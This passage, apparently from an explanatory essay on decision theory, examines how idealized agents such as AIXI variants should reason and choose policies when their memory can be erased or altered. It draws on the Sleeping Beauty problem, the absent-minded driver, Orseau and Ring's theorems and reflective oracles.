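Physicists call this effect the detection loophole. If a detector misses some particles, and which ones it misses depends on the setting and the shared instructions, the remaining results can seem to violate the limit. A physicist can count the failures, but Alice doesn't remember hers, which puts her in the same position as Beauty with her weekly log.

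### Does the future depend only on the present state?

Müller assumes that the probability of everything Alice will observe, including the time on any clock, depends only on her present state. This means she can't use her watch to find out whether she has been through the run several times, even though it should then be later than the 9:00 she remembers seeing. Since her state x is the same before and after a forgotten run, her watch must be just as likely to show 9:00 as it was before, and it will seem to her that nothing has happened.

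The assumption also limits what Alice can learn from the distant device. That device gave a result in the forgotten run too, and somebody there may have written it down. If the result were correlated with her forgetting, she could later read it and learn something about whether she had forgotten a run. So the result must be independent of her forgetting, given the settings, as it is in the example. With setting 0, she forgets under B and C, and for either distant setting one of these gives +1 and the other −1. Müller proves that this independence prevents Alice from using the correlations to send or receive messages. Quantum correlations can't carry messages either, so his example has two features in common with quantum theory.

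But a world that meets these conditions would be very odd. Müller imagines that Alice is a light year from her home planet, where crowds watch each distant result and dance accordingly. If she forgets three runs, the crowds have danced to four results, and she must eventually hear about the right one. Müller suggests that the underlying computation would have to run several versions of the planet in parallel and match one of them with Alice later. He admits that the derivation involves "speculation and handwaving".

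For an ordinary agent with an alterable memory, the assumption is false. If someone tears out the diary's only page every night, the agent's memory is the same every morning, but tomorrow's weather still depends on today's weather, not on the diary. Similarly, the behavior of Orseau and Ring's memory-modifying environments may depend on internal records that the agent can't see.

Shangri-La shows that Müller's assumption is much stronger than the rule about present evidence. Suppose the traveller is about to check her boots for sand. Under the rule, she should assign a probability of one half to finding it, whichever road she took. But she did take a particular road, and if it was the one through the mountains, she will find no sand. On Müller's assumption, the chance of finding sand is the same whichever road she took, because her memories are the same either way. An agent can follow the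 rule without accepting the assumption, which seems wiser for most purposes.

### Has Müller solved the problem since?

At the end of *Law without law*, Müller suggests that a theory with erasure will probably need observer states with more structure than bit strings have. He warns against getting that structure by copying the details of human brains, because he wants to know what it means to be an observer in general. He doesn't propose a particular structure.

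Müller's later theory, algorithmic idealism, starts from broader postulates. A "self state" is any pattern that one can be at a given moment. Some universal method of induction gives each possible next self state an objective likelihood. Müller doesn't say which method, and he allows for likelihoods that aren't single probabilities. These postulates allow forgetting because they don't require the next state to contain the present one.

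The only version Müller works out is still the "bit model", in which x is followed by x0 or x1, so every state contains a complete record of the earlier ones. He calls this unrealistic for human observers and an "artefact" of how researchers have developed algorithmic information theory. In the July 2025 version of the paper, he describes an improved model as current work, so the problem of forgetting remains unsolved there.

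Algorithmic idealism changes what Beauty can ask. According to Müller, an observer with several identical copies is the pattern they all share, rather than one of the copies that doesn't know which it is. Beauty would then have no hidden fact to discover about whether today is Monday or Tuesday, and could only ask what she will see when she looks at a calendar. The answer again depends on the lengths of programs. But Müller accepts only predictions that hold for every universal machine, and a difference of a few bits can change with the choice of machine, so the bit model gives her no particular probability.

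### Could forgetting change what happens?

Mitra (2018), in *Changing the past by forgetting*, also argues that erasing a memory can reopen a question the observer had already settled, but he assumes an external world that follows ordinary quantum physics. He adopts the many-worlds interpretation, in which a measurement with several possible results leads to several branches of the universe, with an observer in each. He also assumes that a finite, classical description captures everything an observer can experience at a given moment. This lets him say exactly what erasure does, which Müller can't yet do.

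In his main example, a machine observer backs up its memory every day. If it learns of an unavoidable disaster, it restores the last backup. It also restores the backup at random in a fraction q of the cases in which it has heard of no disaster. If the probability of learning of a disaster is p, the probability of a reset is

p + (1 − p)q,

and the probability that an observer who has just been reset will then learn of a disaster is

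p / (p + (1 − p)q).

If p is one in a thousand and q is one in ten, then out of a million equally weighted branches, 1,000 contain a disaster and 99,900 contain a random reset. Just after the reset, the observers in all 100,900 of these branches have the same memory, and about 1 per cent of them will later hear of a disaster.

Mitra notes that these formulas also hold in a classical world, where they have a trivial explanation. The observer has forgotten why it reset its memory, and most resets are random. Its credence in a disaster should therefore fall to 1 per cent, just as the traveller's credence in heads falls to one half, but any disaster it detected before the reset is still coming. Under many worlds, however, Mitra thinks the observer can be almost sure of escaping, because the restored state is the same in every branch and so the reason for the reset is no longer determined for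 the observer. He concludes that there is no benefit in testing for disasters that nobody can prevent.

One objection to this conclusion is that the backup must already have differed between the branches that were heading for disaster and those that weren't. Mitra replies that the exact quantum state may well have differed, but that there is no reason to think the observer's experience did.

His own arithmetic gives a better reason for doubt. The two probabilities multiply to p, the original chance of disaster. After the resets, 1,000 branches still contain a disaster and an observer. The observer who knew of the disaster reduces her risk only if she counts all 100,900 reset observers as her own future. The observers who reset at random and had heard of no disaster then take on the risk she sheds.

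Experiments can't easily settle the matter. Mitra cites a proposal by the physicist David Deutsch for testing many worlds with a reversible measurement. An observer prepares a particle whose spin is certain to measure "up" in one direction, then measures its spin in a different direction. A perfectly reversible process undoes this second measurement and erases the observer's memory of the result, but not the memory of having made the measurement. If many worlds is correct, measuring in the original direction will then give "up" every time. If measurement instead makes the quantum state collapse to a single result, the final measurement will give "up" only half the time. But the test works only if no trace of the erased result remains anywhere. Mitra's machine dumps its old memories into its surroundings, which leaves such traces, so no later measurement could show whether its reset had changed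 anything.

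## Why can a random policy beat every deterministic one when memory is unreliable?

A deterministic agent takes the same action every time it finds the same memory state. If its memory is a complete history, this is no disadvantage, because no history occurs twice. But an environment that rewrites the memory can bring back an old state and then reward only a different action from the one the agent took before. The deterministic agent will repeat its old action and miss the reward, which a random policy would sometimes get. Orseau and Ring prove this in Theorem 3, and game theorists study the same effect in a puzzle about a driver who can't remember which exits he has passed.

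### Why a complete history makes randomness unnecessary

Suppose that after some history, going left is worth 5 and going right is worth 3. Choosing between them with a fair coin is then worth 4. A random choice is worth a weighted average of the actions' values, which can't exceed the highest value. AIXI's recursion therefore loses no value by taking the maximum at every history.

Instead of tossing a coin at every step, a random agent could toss all its coins in advance and write down one result for each possible history. Following such a list is a deterministic policy, and drawing the list at random gives the same behaviour as tossing the coins along the way. The random agent's expected reward is therefore an average over lists, and at least one list must do as well as the average. *Randomness for Free* (2010) uses this argument for agents that see their environment only partially but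 remember everything they have seen.

The argument fails if the same memory state can occur twice in one life. The list has a single entry for that state, so an agent following the list acts the same way both times, while an agent that tosses a coin each time may act differently the second time.

Game theorists use the term imperfect recall for any loss of information that a player once had. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, call a player absentminded if the player can't tell a decision point from an earlier one on the same path. Following a 1957 result of Isbell's, they prove that randomising can beat every deterministic plan only if the player is absentminded. Otherwise, the expected payoff is linear in the probabilities at each decision, so giving some action probability 1 maximises it. An absentminded player must use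 the same probabilities at decision points they can't tell apart, so the payoff can contain a product such as p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2.

Other kinds of forgetting don't make randomness useful. If the traveller in Shangri-La has to guess once which road she took, a coin does no better than her best fixed guess. Tossing a coin once at the start and keeping to the result doesn't help even an absentminded player, because the expected payoff is then the average of the payoffs from two deterministic plans.

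### An environment that rewards only a change

In Theorem 3, the environment's output again becomes the agent's whole memory. The environment can output either o₀, with a reward of 0, or o₁, with a reward of 1.

- At step 1 the memory is empty. The environment outputs o₀ whatever the agent does.
- At step 2 the agent acts with o₀ in its memory. The environment stores this action, a₂, and outputs o₀ again.
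- From step 3 on, the environment compares each new action with a₂. It outputs o₀ if they are the same and o₁ if they differ.

At step 3, a deterministic agent finds o₀ in its memory, as it did at step 2, so it takes a₂ again. The environment outputs o₀, so the agent keeps taking a₂ forever and earns 0. The environment ignores the first action because the agent chose it with an empty memory and might act differently with o₀ in its memory.

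Now take an agent that picks each of its |A| actions with equal probability. It repeats a₂ with probability 1/|A| and earns 1 otherwise, so its average reward approaches 1 − 1/|A|. Orseau and Ring's proof mistakenly gives the average as 1/|A|. The two figures agree only for two actions, and with ten actions the agent averages 0.9 rather than 0.1. The theorem still holds because it requires only a positive gap, and the correct figure makes the gap larger when there are more than two actions.

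Another random policy does better here than choosing uniformly. An agent with three levers could toss a coin between left and middle whenever its memory holds o₀, and always pull right when it holds o₁. Its second action is then left or middle. As soon as a later toss picks the other lever, the agent earns 1, finds o₁ in its memory and pulls right from then on, earning 1 each time. On average it tosses the coin three times in total.

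Whether a deterministic policy is optimal for a universal agent depends on the agent's prior. Orseau and Ring go further than their Theorem 3 when they conclude that "the optimal agent cannot be deterministic". The theorem shows that one can't assume a deterministic policy will be optimal, but it concerns one environment, while a universal agent maximises an average over many. Consider two worlds that show the agent each reward and then blank its memory before its next action counts. One world rewards an action that differs from the last one that counted, and the other rewards a repetition. An agent that goes left with probability p and right otherwise earns an average of 2p(1 − p) per counted action in the first world and 1 − 2p(1 − p) in the second. The agent should therefore toss a fair coin if the prior gives the first world more weight, and always take the same action if it gives the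 second more.

### The absent-minded driver

In Piccione and Rubinstein's example, a man plans his drive home from a bar. He should leave the highway at the second exit, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and at the second he won't remember passing the first.

If he plans to exit, he takes the first exit and gets 0. If he plans to continue, he gets 1, which is the best a deterministic plan can do. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so his expected payoff is

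4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

A fair coin gives 1.25. The best choice is p = 2/3, which gives 4/3.

A problem arises when he reaches an exit and reconsiders his plan. If he planned to continue every time, he will pass both exits, so he gives each a probability of one half. Exiting now seems to be worth ½ · 0 + ½ · 4 = 2, which is better than the motel. But he knew at the bar that he would reach an exit, and his preferences haven't changed.

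Randomising doesn't remove the conflict. Under the 2/3 plan, he always sees the first exit and sees the second on two trips out of three, so the exit in front of him is the first with probability 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. If he now adopts a new probability p for this exit and any later one, his expected payoff is

0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p).

Keeping p = 2/3 gives an expected payoff of 1.6, but p = 1/3 gives 1.8. If he switches, his belief about where he is changes, so he has to calculate again. His belief and his choice are consistent only if he continues with probability 4/9, and a plan to do that from the start has an expected payoff of just 1.19.

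### Should the driver change his plan?

Aumann, Hart and Perry argue in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that there is no paradox, because the driver at one exit can decide only what to do there and must take his behaviour at the other exit as given. If he would continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit, exiting now is worth 0.4 · 4 = 1.6 and continuing is worth 0.6 · 2 + 0.4 · 1 = 1.6, so he gains nothing by departing from the plan.

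The best plan always passes this test, but bad plans can pass it too. Suppose an agent hides a key in one of two drawers and later looks for it without remembering which drawer it used. Finding the key scores 2 in the right-hand drawer and 1 in the left-hand drawer, and not finding it scores 0. If the agent plans to use the left-hand drawer both times, changing either choice alone lowers its score to 0, even though using the right-hand drawer both times would score 2. The agent therefore needs to compare whole plans instead of checking one memory state at a time. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) shows that finding even a nearly optimal plan is computationally hard in general, though this is no obstacle for an agent with unlimited computing power.

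Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, avoids the conflict by treating the driver as two agents, with chance deciding which of them reaches the first exit. If both must use the same probability, the solution is again 2/3. Without that requirement, there is another solution, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Half the time the agent who continues comes first and they get 4. Otherwise they get 0, so the average is 2. A single driver can't achieve this without knowing which of the two agents he is, so the game isn't quite the original problem.

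Schwarz (2008) argues in *The Absentminded Driver* that the paradox depends on the one-third answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem. The 0.6 probability of being at the first exit comes from counting twice any trip that reaches both exits, just as the one-third answer counts two wakings. A driver who prefers the one-half answer keeps the trip probabilities he had at the bar, so every plan has the same expected payoff as before and continuing with probability 2/3 is still best. This works only if he recalculates his beliefs for each plan he considers. If he keeps his belief from the old plan, which under the one-half answer gives a 2/3 probability of being at the first exit, he will want to continue with probability 5/12.

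Milano and Perea (2024), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, accept that the best choice changes. In their second model, the driver learns at an exit that he isn't already in the dangerous area, and he should then continue with probability 0.53. This probability maximises the average payoff of a trip divided by the expected number of exits he sees, but it lowers the average payoff itself from 1.33 to 1.28.

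Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, answer their critics with a variant in which a computer program makes the choice at each exit. Before the program acts, it offers the driver the option of replacing it with another that continues with a different probability from then on. If the current program continues with probability 2/3 and the new one with probability 1/3, the earlier calculation gives an expected payoff of 1.6 for refusing and 1.8 for accepting. However, a driver who accepts for this reason will do so at the first exit on every trip, and his average payoff will be 4/3 − 3/9 = 1. The calculation that gave 1.8 assumed a 40 per cent chance that he was already at the second exit, but he could be there with the option still open only if he had refused at the first.

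This is a strong reason for an agent to keep to its plan, although Piccione and Rubinstein say they are "still confused" about how to resolve the paradox. The dispute is about how the agent should reason at the exit. In their first paper, they call commitment to the original plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior". The designer of an artificial agent can choose its policy before the trip begins.

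### Does the randomness have to be real?

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, study policies that depend only on the current observation. Their example has two states that look the same and two actions, A and B. In the first state, A gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the second state, while B gives −R and leaves the agent where it is. In the second state, the roles of A and B are reversed. An agent that always chooses A gets R at most once and then −R at every step. An agent that chooses by flipping a fair coin averages 0 per step. But an agent that alternates between A and B loses R at most once and then gains R at every step. To do this, it needs to remember only one bit: which action comes next.

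One reliable bit also solves the other two problems. The driver can use it to record whether he has passed an exit. In Theorem 3's environment, the agent can use it to take one action at step 2 and a different one from then on.

| Problem | Best deterministic policy without the bit | A random policy without the bit | Deterministic policy with one reliable bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 3, two actions, average reward | 0 | 1/2 (fair coin) | 1 |
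| Absent-minded driver, payoff per trip | 1 | 4/3 | 4 |
| Two states that look the same, average reward | −R | 0 (fair coin) | R |

Randomness is therefore a partial substitute for memory, and sometimes a poor one. Suppose a door opens after one particular sequence of 20 presses on two keys. A deterministic agent with no memory presses the same key every time, so it fails unless the code is that key repeated 20 times. If the agent instead picks each key by a fair coin flip, it has about a one in a million chance of entering the code in any given 20 presses.

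Orseau and Ring's proof needs only an agent that can act differently when the same memory state comes back, but their definition of a random policy requires more. They define it as one whose actions no deterministic algorithm can compute, and which may act differently if the same agent is run twice in the same environment. The alternating agent meets neither condition, yet it would earn at least half the maximum reward in Theorem 3's environment.

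An ordinary pseudorandom number generator would therefore be enough, provided that the environment can't reset it. The generator is deterministic and calculates each number from a stored internal state. If the environment restores an earlier state, the generator produces the same numbers again and the agent repeats itself. Alexander and colleagues' fixed pool of random numbers has the same weakness unless the agent's place in the pool is protected. But a protected place is a small piece of reliable memory, which the agent could use as a clock. An agent with no reliable memory needs something like a physical coin, which gives a fresh result that doesn't depend on any state the environment can restore.

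The environment in Theorem 3 gives 0 to every deterministic agent whose only memory is the one the environment rewrites, and it does this without predicting anything. Unpredictability protects an agent against a different kind of environment. If an environment contains a copy of a computable agent, including its pseudorandom generator, it can reward only the actions that the copy doesn't take. That agent earns 0 even if nobody touches its memory, and a coin that the environment can't predict would help it. But a different deterministic agent could do very well in the same environment.

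## How does an agent choose actions when it does not know what it did before?

An agent that may have lost part of its past can choose a whole policy in advance by comparing how well each policy would do on average across all the environments that might alter its memory. Orseau and Ring define the optimal policy this way. Choosing one action at a time is harder, because what the agent should believe about its past depends on how it chooses its actions. Orseau and Ring handle this by treating every sequence of past actions as equally likely, but this can make an agent distrust an accurate record. Agents that can predict their own behaviour can judge their memories better, although most research on them assumes that memory is reliable.

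### Choosing a whole policy

In the model for agents that know their memory can change, the environment's output at each step is again the agent's entire next memory state. A policy π gives each action a a probability π(a | m) for each memory state m. It has to allow for chance, because a random policy can beat every deterministic one in some of these environments. The value of π in an environment ν, after the true history h, is

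V(π, ν, h) = the sum over a of π(a | m) · the sum over o of ν(o | h, a) · [ γₜ · u(o) + V(π, ν, hao) ],

where m is the last observation in h. The overall value of π is

V(π) = the sum over ν of w(ν) · V(π, ν, h₀),

where h₀ is the empty history and w(ν) is the prior weight of ν. The optimal policy is the one with the highest V(π).

Unlike AIXI's recursion, which maximizes over the next action at every history, this one contains no maximum. The agent's action depends only on its memory m, but the environment's response depends on the full history h, so the calculation uses what really happened even though the agent cannot access it. A reward counts at the step it arrives, even if the environment later erases every trace of it.

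The prior weights also never change, but evidence still affects what the agent does, because a policy can choose different actions for different memory states. Suppose one of two levers gives a reward of 1, with each equally likely to be the rewarding one, and the agent's memory reads either "left" or "right". The prior gives weight 0.7 to a world where the memory is intact and the lever named in it is the rewarding one, and weight 0.3 to a world where the memory has been altered to name the other lever. Pulling the lever named in memory is then worth 0.7 on average, pulling the other is worth 0.3, and ignoring the memory is worth 0.5. The agent can compare these policies without calculating the probability of finding "left" in its memory.

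Orseau and Ring look for the best policy among those that are approximable, meaning that a computer can produce estimates that converge to the policy's probabilities. That set may have no best policy. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that AIXI isn't approximable, although a version that comes within any chosen ε of the highest value is. Approximable policies that come this close seem to exist here too, because late steps and very improbable memory states have little effect on V(π). A finite table of memory states and action probabilities can therefore come as close to the highest value as one likes, though this argument doesn't show how to find the right table.

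### The regress

Orseau and Ring call their definition "not very informative" because it doesn't assign a probability to m. They want a rule closer to AIXI's, in which an agent that finds m in its memory works out which environment it is probably in and then picks the best action.

Suppose an agent hides a key in one of two drawers and later looks for it, with the same memory both times. Deciding where to look is hard because the agent has to know where it probably put the key. That depends on which drawer it chooses when its memory is in this state, which is the choice it is trying to make.

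Looking ahead makes the choice harder, because to value an action, the agent has to predict what it will do with its next memory state. It won't know then what its memory held before, so it will have to consider every state that could have come first, including the present one, and what it would have done in each. AIXI avoids the problem because it knows its past. Orseau and Ring point out that the calculation is straightforward when either the past or the future is known.

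V(π) doesn't have this problem, because it evaluates one policy at a time and each policy specifies what the agent did as well as what it will do. If the agent chooses the left-hand drawer with probability p whenever its memory is in this state, its expected score is

p² · 1 + (1 − p)² · 2,

which is highest at p = 0. The agent should always use the right-hand drawer. Once it has that policy, it can conclude that the key is in the right-hand drawer. So the policy comes first and the belief follows from it, which seems to be the right order whenever a designer can fix the policy in advance.

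### Averaging over every possible past

Orseau and Ring end the regress differently, by leaving the agent's policy out of its past. For a passive predictor, they defined the probability of a memory state by drawing an environment and a step at random. For an agent that acts, they also average over every sequence of actions it could have taken:

ρ\*(m) = the sum of w(q) · γₜ / (Γ · |A|^t) over all q, t and a₁…aₜ for which q outputs m at step t.

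Here |A| is the number of available actions, so |A|^t is the number of action sequences of length t. The formula gives the probability of finding m if the agent had picked each past action uniformly at random. The paper adds that one could use this probability to write equations like AIXI's, but it doesn't write them out.

The examples use two actions, 0 and 1, and three environments. The copying environment fills the memory with the agent's actions so far. The constant environment always outputs the same string. The print-ones environment outputs a string of t ones at step t, whatever the agent does.

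Suppose the memory holds 20 bits, and the copying and print-ones programs are each 5 bits long. The constant program needs 5 bits of instructions and 9 more to specify the length of its string. If the string is random, the program needs another 20 bits to spell it out, for a total of 34. If the string is all ones, 14 bits are enough.

| Memory | Discount | Copying | Constant | Print ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
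| 20 random bits | 2^(−t) | 0.05% | 99.95% | 0% |
| 20 random bits | 1/(t(t+1)) | 55% | 45% | 0% |
| 20 ones | 2^(−t) | under 0.0000001% | 99.95% | 0.05% |
| 20 ones | 1/(t(t+1)) | 0.00005% | 45% | 55% |

The copying environment produces a particular 20-bit string only if the agent takes 20 particular actions, which carries a penalty of a factor of 2^20. For the random string, the constant environment is penalized by the same factor, because its program must specify all 20 bits. These penalties cancel, so the comparison comes down to the discount at step 20 against the 9 bits for the length. With the slower discount, these nearly balance.

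Orseau and Ring conclude that the copying environment has little influence. For the random string, this conclusion depends on their approximation, which counts 20 bits for the string and none for its length, and would put the constant environment ahead by 420 to 1 under the slower discount. The conclusion is much firmer for the string of ones, because the constant and print-ones environments have short programs for it, while the copying environment still loses a factor of 2^20.

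### Pasts that the agent would never have produced

The string of ones also shows that the average is flawed because it ignores the agent's policy. Suppose the agent chooses 1 whenever its memory is empty or contains only ones. In the copying environment, the agent will certainly find 20 ones after 20 steps. The formula gives that outcome a probability of about one in a million, because it treats each action as a coin toss.

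The obvious correction is to replace 1/|A|^t with the probability that the agent's own policy would have produced those actions. With the slower discount, this raises the copying environment's share from about one in two million to 35 per cent. The print-ones environment also has 35 per cent, and the constant one has 29 per cent. The correction affects what the agent should do, because in the copying environment a 0 would go into its memory, while in the other two its actions have no effect.

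The average can also make the opposite mistake. If the memory holds a random string that the policy would never have produced, the copying environment is impossible, but it still has a 55 per cent share in the table under the slower discount.

The hypothesis that the agent's record is accurate loses half its weight for every choice between two actions, even when the agent was certain to choose as it did. The hypothesis that the environment ignored the agent and wrote the actions itself loses weight only according to the length of the program that writes them. If the agent behaves in a regular way, as deterministic agents often do, that program can be very short. The agent may therefore conclude that the environment fabricated an orderly record of its actions.

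The absent-minded driver shows how this can lower an agent's payoff. Suppose there is no time discount and the driver assumes that he tossed a fair coin at any exit he has already passed. Under that assumption, he reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on half of them, so he assigns a probability of 2/3 to being at the first. If he then chooses the probability of continuing that maximizes his expected payoff when used at this exit and any later one, he chooses 5/12. His average payoff is about 1.15, compared with 1.25 for a fair coin and 1.33 for the best plan.

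Putting the agent's actual policy into the formula removes these errors but brings back the regress. The agent needs a policy and a set of beliefs that are consistent with each other.

### Agents that can predict themselves

Researchers have other reasons to study agents that reason about their own choices. Some want an agent to predict opponents as powerful as itself, and others want it to learn by imitation or cooperate with agents like itself. Except for a forum proposal about copies, the work described below gives the agent a complete and accurate record of its past. It provides tools for studying altered memory but doesn't address that problem directly.

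Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) note in *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* that AIXI can't accurately model a game against another AIXI, because it has no exact model of itself. If its hypotheses can consult an ordinary oracle, a device that answers questions no program can answer, the same problem recurs, because the agent that uses these hypotheses is too powerful for any of them to model exactly.

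A reflective oracle avoids this by sometimes answering at random. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes a query as a machine, an input and a threshold p, where the machine may consult the same oracle. The oracle answers yes if the machine outputs 1 with probability above p and no if the probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

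Suppose a machine queries an oracle about whether the machine's own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either fixed answer would be wrong, because the machine would never output 1 if the answer were always yes and would always output 1 if it were always no. A reflective oracle instead answers yes at random half the time. The machine then outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, the case in which the oracle may answer randomly.

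Some machines never halt on some inputs, so their output probabilities add up to less than 1. The oracle's answers also determine how to divide the missing probability between the outputs 0 and 1, so every hypothesis becomes an ordinary probability distribution rather than a semimeasure. The same oracle makes the mixture's forecasts computable, so a predictor can be one of its own hypotheses.

Fallenstein and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) use this to define reflective AIXI, whose environments can contain other copies of reflective AIXI. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) shows that when agents of this kind know the game and play each other, they play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* explains that any randomness in their strategies comes from the oracle's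 answers.

An agent that has to learn how other agents behave needs a prior that gives their actual policies positive probability. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) is about finding such a prior. This is difficult because each agent's policy depends on its beliefs about the others, so a set of possible policies may not contain the best responses to its own members. With a reflective oracle, the set can contain these responses.

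Reflective AIXI is also easier to approximate than AIXI. Some reflective oracles are computable in the limit, so a program can estimate their answers, with estimates that eventually settle. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an important advantage because it gives reflective AIXI an algorithm that can be stopped at any time for a provisional answer. They consider reflective AIXI's main drawback to be its unlimited use of computation.

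A reflective oracle could supply the missing policy for an agent with an unreliable memory. The agent could ask how it would act in any memory state, including its present one, and the answers would be consistent with what it then did. But a consistent policy can be a bad one. In the drawers example, choosing left with probability 2/3 is consistent, as are always choosing left and always choosing right, but it scores only 2/3 on average. Different oracles could give different policies, whereas maximising V(π) selects the best one.

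### Altered memory as a fresh copy

The input tape of reflective AIXI is as permanent as that of AIXI, so the agent has no hypothesis under which its own record shrinks. A proposal from an online forum gets round this by treating the agent with the altered memory as a new agent:

1. When somebody alters the memory, the environment stops running the original agent and creates a new one with the same reward function and an empty memory.
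2. It feeds the new agent the false history, then lets it live in the original's place.
3. It gives the original agent whatever total reward the copy earns.

An ordinary environment program couldn't do this, because no program can run AIXI. A program with a reflective oracle can, and the copy can also consider the possibility that somebody created it this way.

A copy with a plausible false history will usually believe that history at first. Suppose the history fits a simple world with a 20-bit program, and the shortest program that includes the tampering has 60 bits. The copy starts out favouring the simple world by 2^40 to 1. When it observes something the simple world rules out, it drops that hypothesis entirely. It may then try a few patched versions of the simple world before it works out what happened.

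The third step has to be changed if rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, because the environment can't then give the original agent 30 points at once for everything its copy earned. It would have to pass on each reward as the copy received it. A larger problem is that the original agent has little reason to expect this arrangement, since its experience before the alteration fits equally well with a program that gives it no reward afterwards. The construction provides a hypothesis under which the agent would care about its successor but doesn't make that hypothesis probable.

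It also leads to bad bets in the Sleeping Beauty problem. The bookmaker offers a £15 bet on tails on Sunday and a £10 bet on heads at each waking, with a few pence added to each. After tails, the agent that wakes on Monday and the copy that wakes on Tuesday are two players in a game. If they give heads a probability of one half and each tails waking a quarter, each gains a few pence on average by accepting, whatever the other does, so both accept. On Sunday the original agent foresees this, treats it as settled, and accepts the first bet as well, so it loses about £5 whichever way the coin lands.

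Maximising V(π) avoids the loss. Accepting at every waking wins £10 on heads and loses £20 on tails, so it loses £5 on average. The optimal policy takes only the Sunday bet.

### One distribution over actions and observations

Wyeth and Hutter's joint AIXI puts the agent inside its own model by using one universal prior for both actions and observations. After a history h and an action a, the weight of a hypothesis ν is proportional to

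w(ν) · ν(ha),

where ν(ha) is the probability that ν gave to everything so far, including the actions. In AIXI, the corresponding factor covers only the observations.

In the world where each observation repeats the agent's last action, the sequence consists of pairs such as 00 and 11. AIXI's mixture contains this echo environment and assigns any run of correct echoes a probability of at least the environment's prior weight. If that weight is 2^(−10), AIXI can give an echo a probability of one half or less at most ten times. Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI has no such limit for some sequences of actions. On those sequences, the probability of an echo keeps falling short of 1 by a fixed amount, so the probability of the whole run shrinks to zero.

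AIXI can treat the echo rule as a complete hypothesis because its hypotheses take the actions as given. In joint AIXI, every hypothesis must also predict the actions. If the actions come from outside the hypothesis class, there may be no hypothesis in the class that predicts them well. A hypothesis that is wrong about the echoes can then gain weight because it happens to predict the actions well. AIXI's own choices are harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so Wyeth and Hutter treat the actions as if an adversary had picked them.

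Normalising the prior fixes this in deterministic environments. The normalised forecast converges to the correct echo, so the probability of the wrong echo must become negligible compared with that of the correct one. The missing probability therefore belongs to programs that stop printing, which means that in these cases joint AIXI keeps assigning some of its probability to there being no echo.

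Whether joint AIXI would ever choose a harmful sequence of actions by itself remains an open question. Wyeth and Hutter think the result for normalised priors probably doesn't extend to environments involving chance, but they have no proof. They also don't know how quickly joint AIXI learns when it does learn.

Kusum answers part of this question for predictors with a reflective oracle by comparing the predictor with a spliced hypothesis. This hypothesis gives every correct echo a probability of 1 and copies the predictor's forecast for every action. The two agree about the actions, so any difference between their total scores comes from the echoes. By dominance, that difference can't exceed the length of the program that describes the splice, plus a constant. If this bound is 30 bits, the predictor can give a correct echo a probability of one half or less at most 30 times, no matter who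 chooses the actions or how.

The argument doesn't work for the ordinary universal prior, because no program can compute its forecasts, so the spliced hypothesis may not be in the mixture. With a reflective oracle, the forecasts are available to the hypotheses. The method also covers environments that involve chance, so the question remains open only for the ordinary normalised prior.

This guarantee holds for any actions, so it could help an agent whose recorded actions come from a forger. But all these theorems concern a sequence that only grows, which means the forger can choose each entry once and can't change it later.

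### Is an agent's own action evidence?

Joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence about the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) defends this kind of learning. Its agents have beliefs about whole universes that include themselves. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so a universal prior gives more weight to some similarity from the start. An agent can then predict others partly by looking at itself. Suppose two copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma, where each gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Each copy can treat its own decision to cooperate as evidence that the other will cooperate too. The paper uses reflective oracles to make such mutual predictions consistent.

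Their agents have complete histories, but the reasoning also seems to apply to one agent at two moments. Beauty's choice on Monday is very good evidence about her choice on Tuesday, so if she gives heads a probability of one half, she refuses the waking bet, as she would under the optimal policy.

This works only if she doesn't also count the second waking in her credence. Suppose the waking bet instead loses £30 on heads and wins £10 at each tails waking. Always accepting it loses £5 on average. If Beauty gives heads a probability of one third and treats her choice as evidence about both wakings, she values the bet at −£10 + £13.33 and accepts it, because she has counted the second waking in both her probabilities and her winnings.

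Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, takes the opposite view, that actions are never evidence for the agent that takes them. His hypotheses also generate both actions and observations, but the weight of a hypothesis p after a history is proportional to

w(p) · the product over k of p(oₖ | everything before oₖ),

which leaves out the probabilities of the agent's own actions. The agent chooses its next action by drawing one from its hypotheses' predictions, in proportion to their weights.

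Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight and agree about how the world responds to every action. The first gives probability 0.9 to the agent pulling the left lever, and the second gives 0.1. The agent draws an action at random and pulls left. If it counted this as evidence, the weight of the first hypothesis would rise to 0.9, and the agent would pull left next time with probability 0.82. It would then favour one hypothesis about the world only because of its own random draw. Ortega's rule does not count the agent's own actions as evidence, so the weights stay equal.

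Other people's actions count as evidence under this rule because the agent receives them as observations. Ortega proves that the agent can learn to act as a teacher would in its place, with only finitely many large errors on average. The proof assumes that the agent can't tell in advance whether it or the teacher will supply the next action, and that who supplies it doesn't depend on what the teacher would have done, beyond what the agent can already see.

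An agent learns nothing about the rest of the world from its own random draw, but it might learn something from the result of its deliberation if other agents deliberate in the same way. How much it can learn depends on its prior. Wyeth and Hutter show that if the prior treats the agent's policy and the environment as independent, the action probabilities cancel out and the agent predicts observations just as AIXI does. An earlier design called Self-AIXI, which predicts its own actions, makes this assumption. Meulemans and colleagues drop it because agents that share an origin or a design aren't independent.

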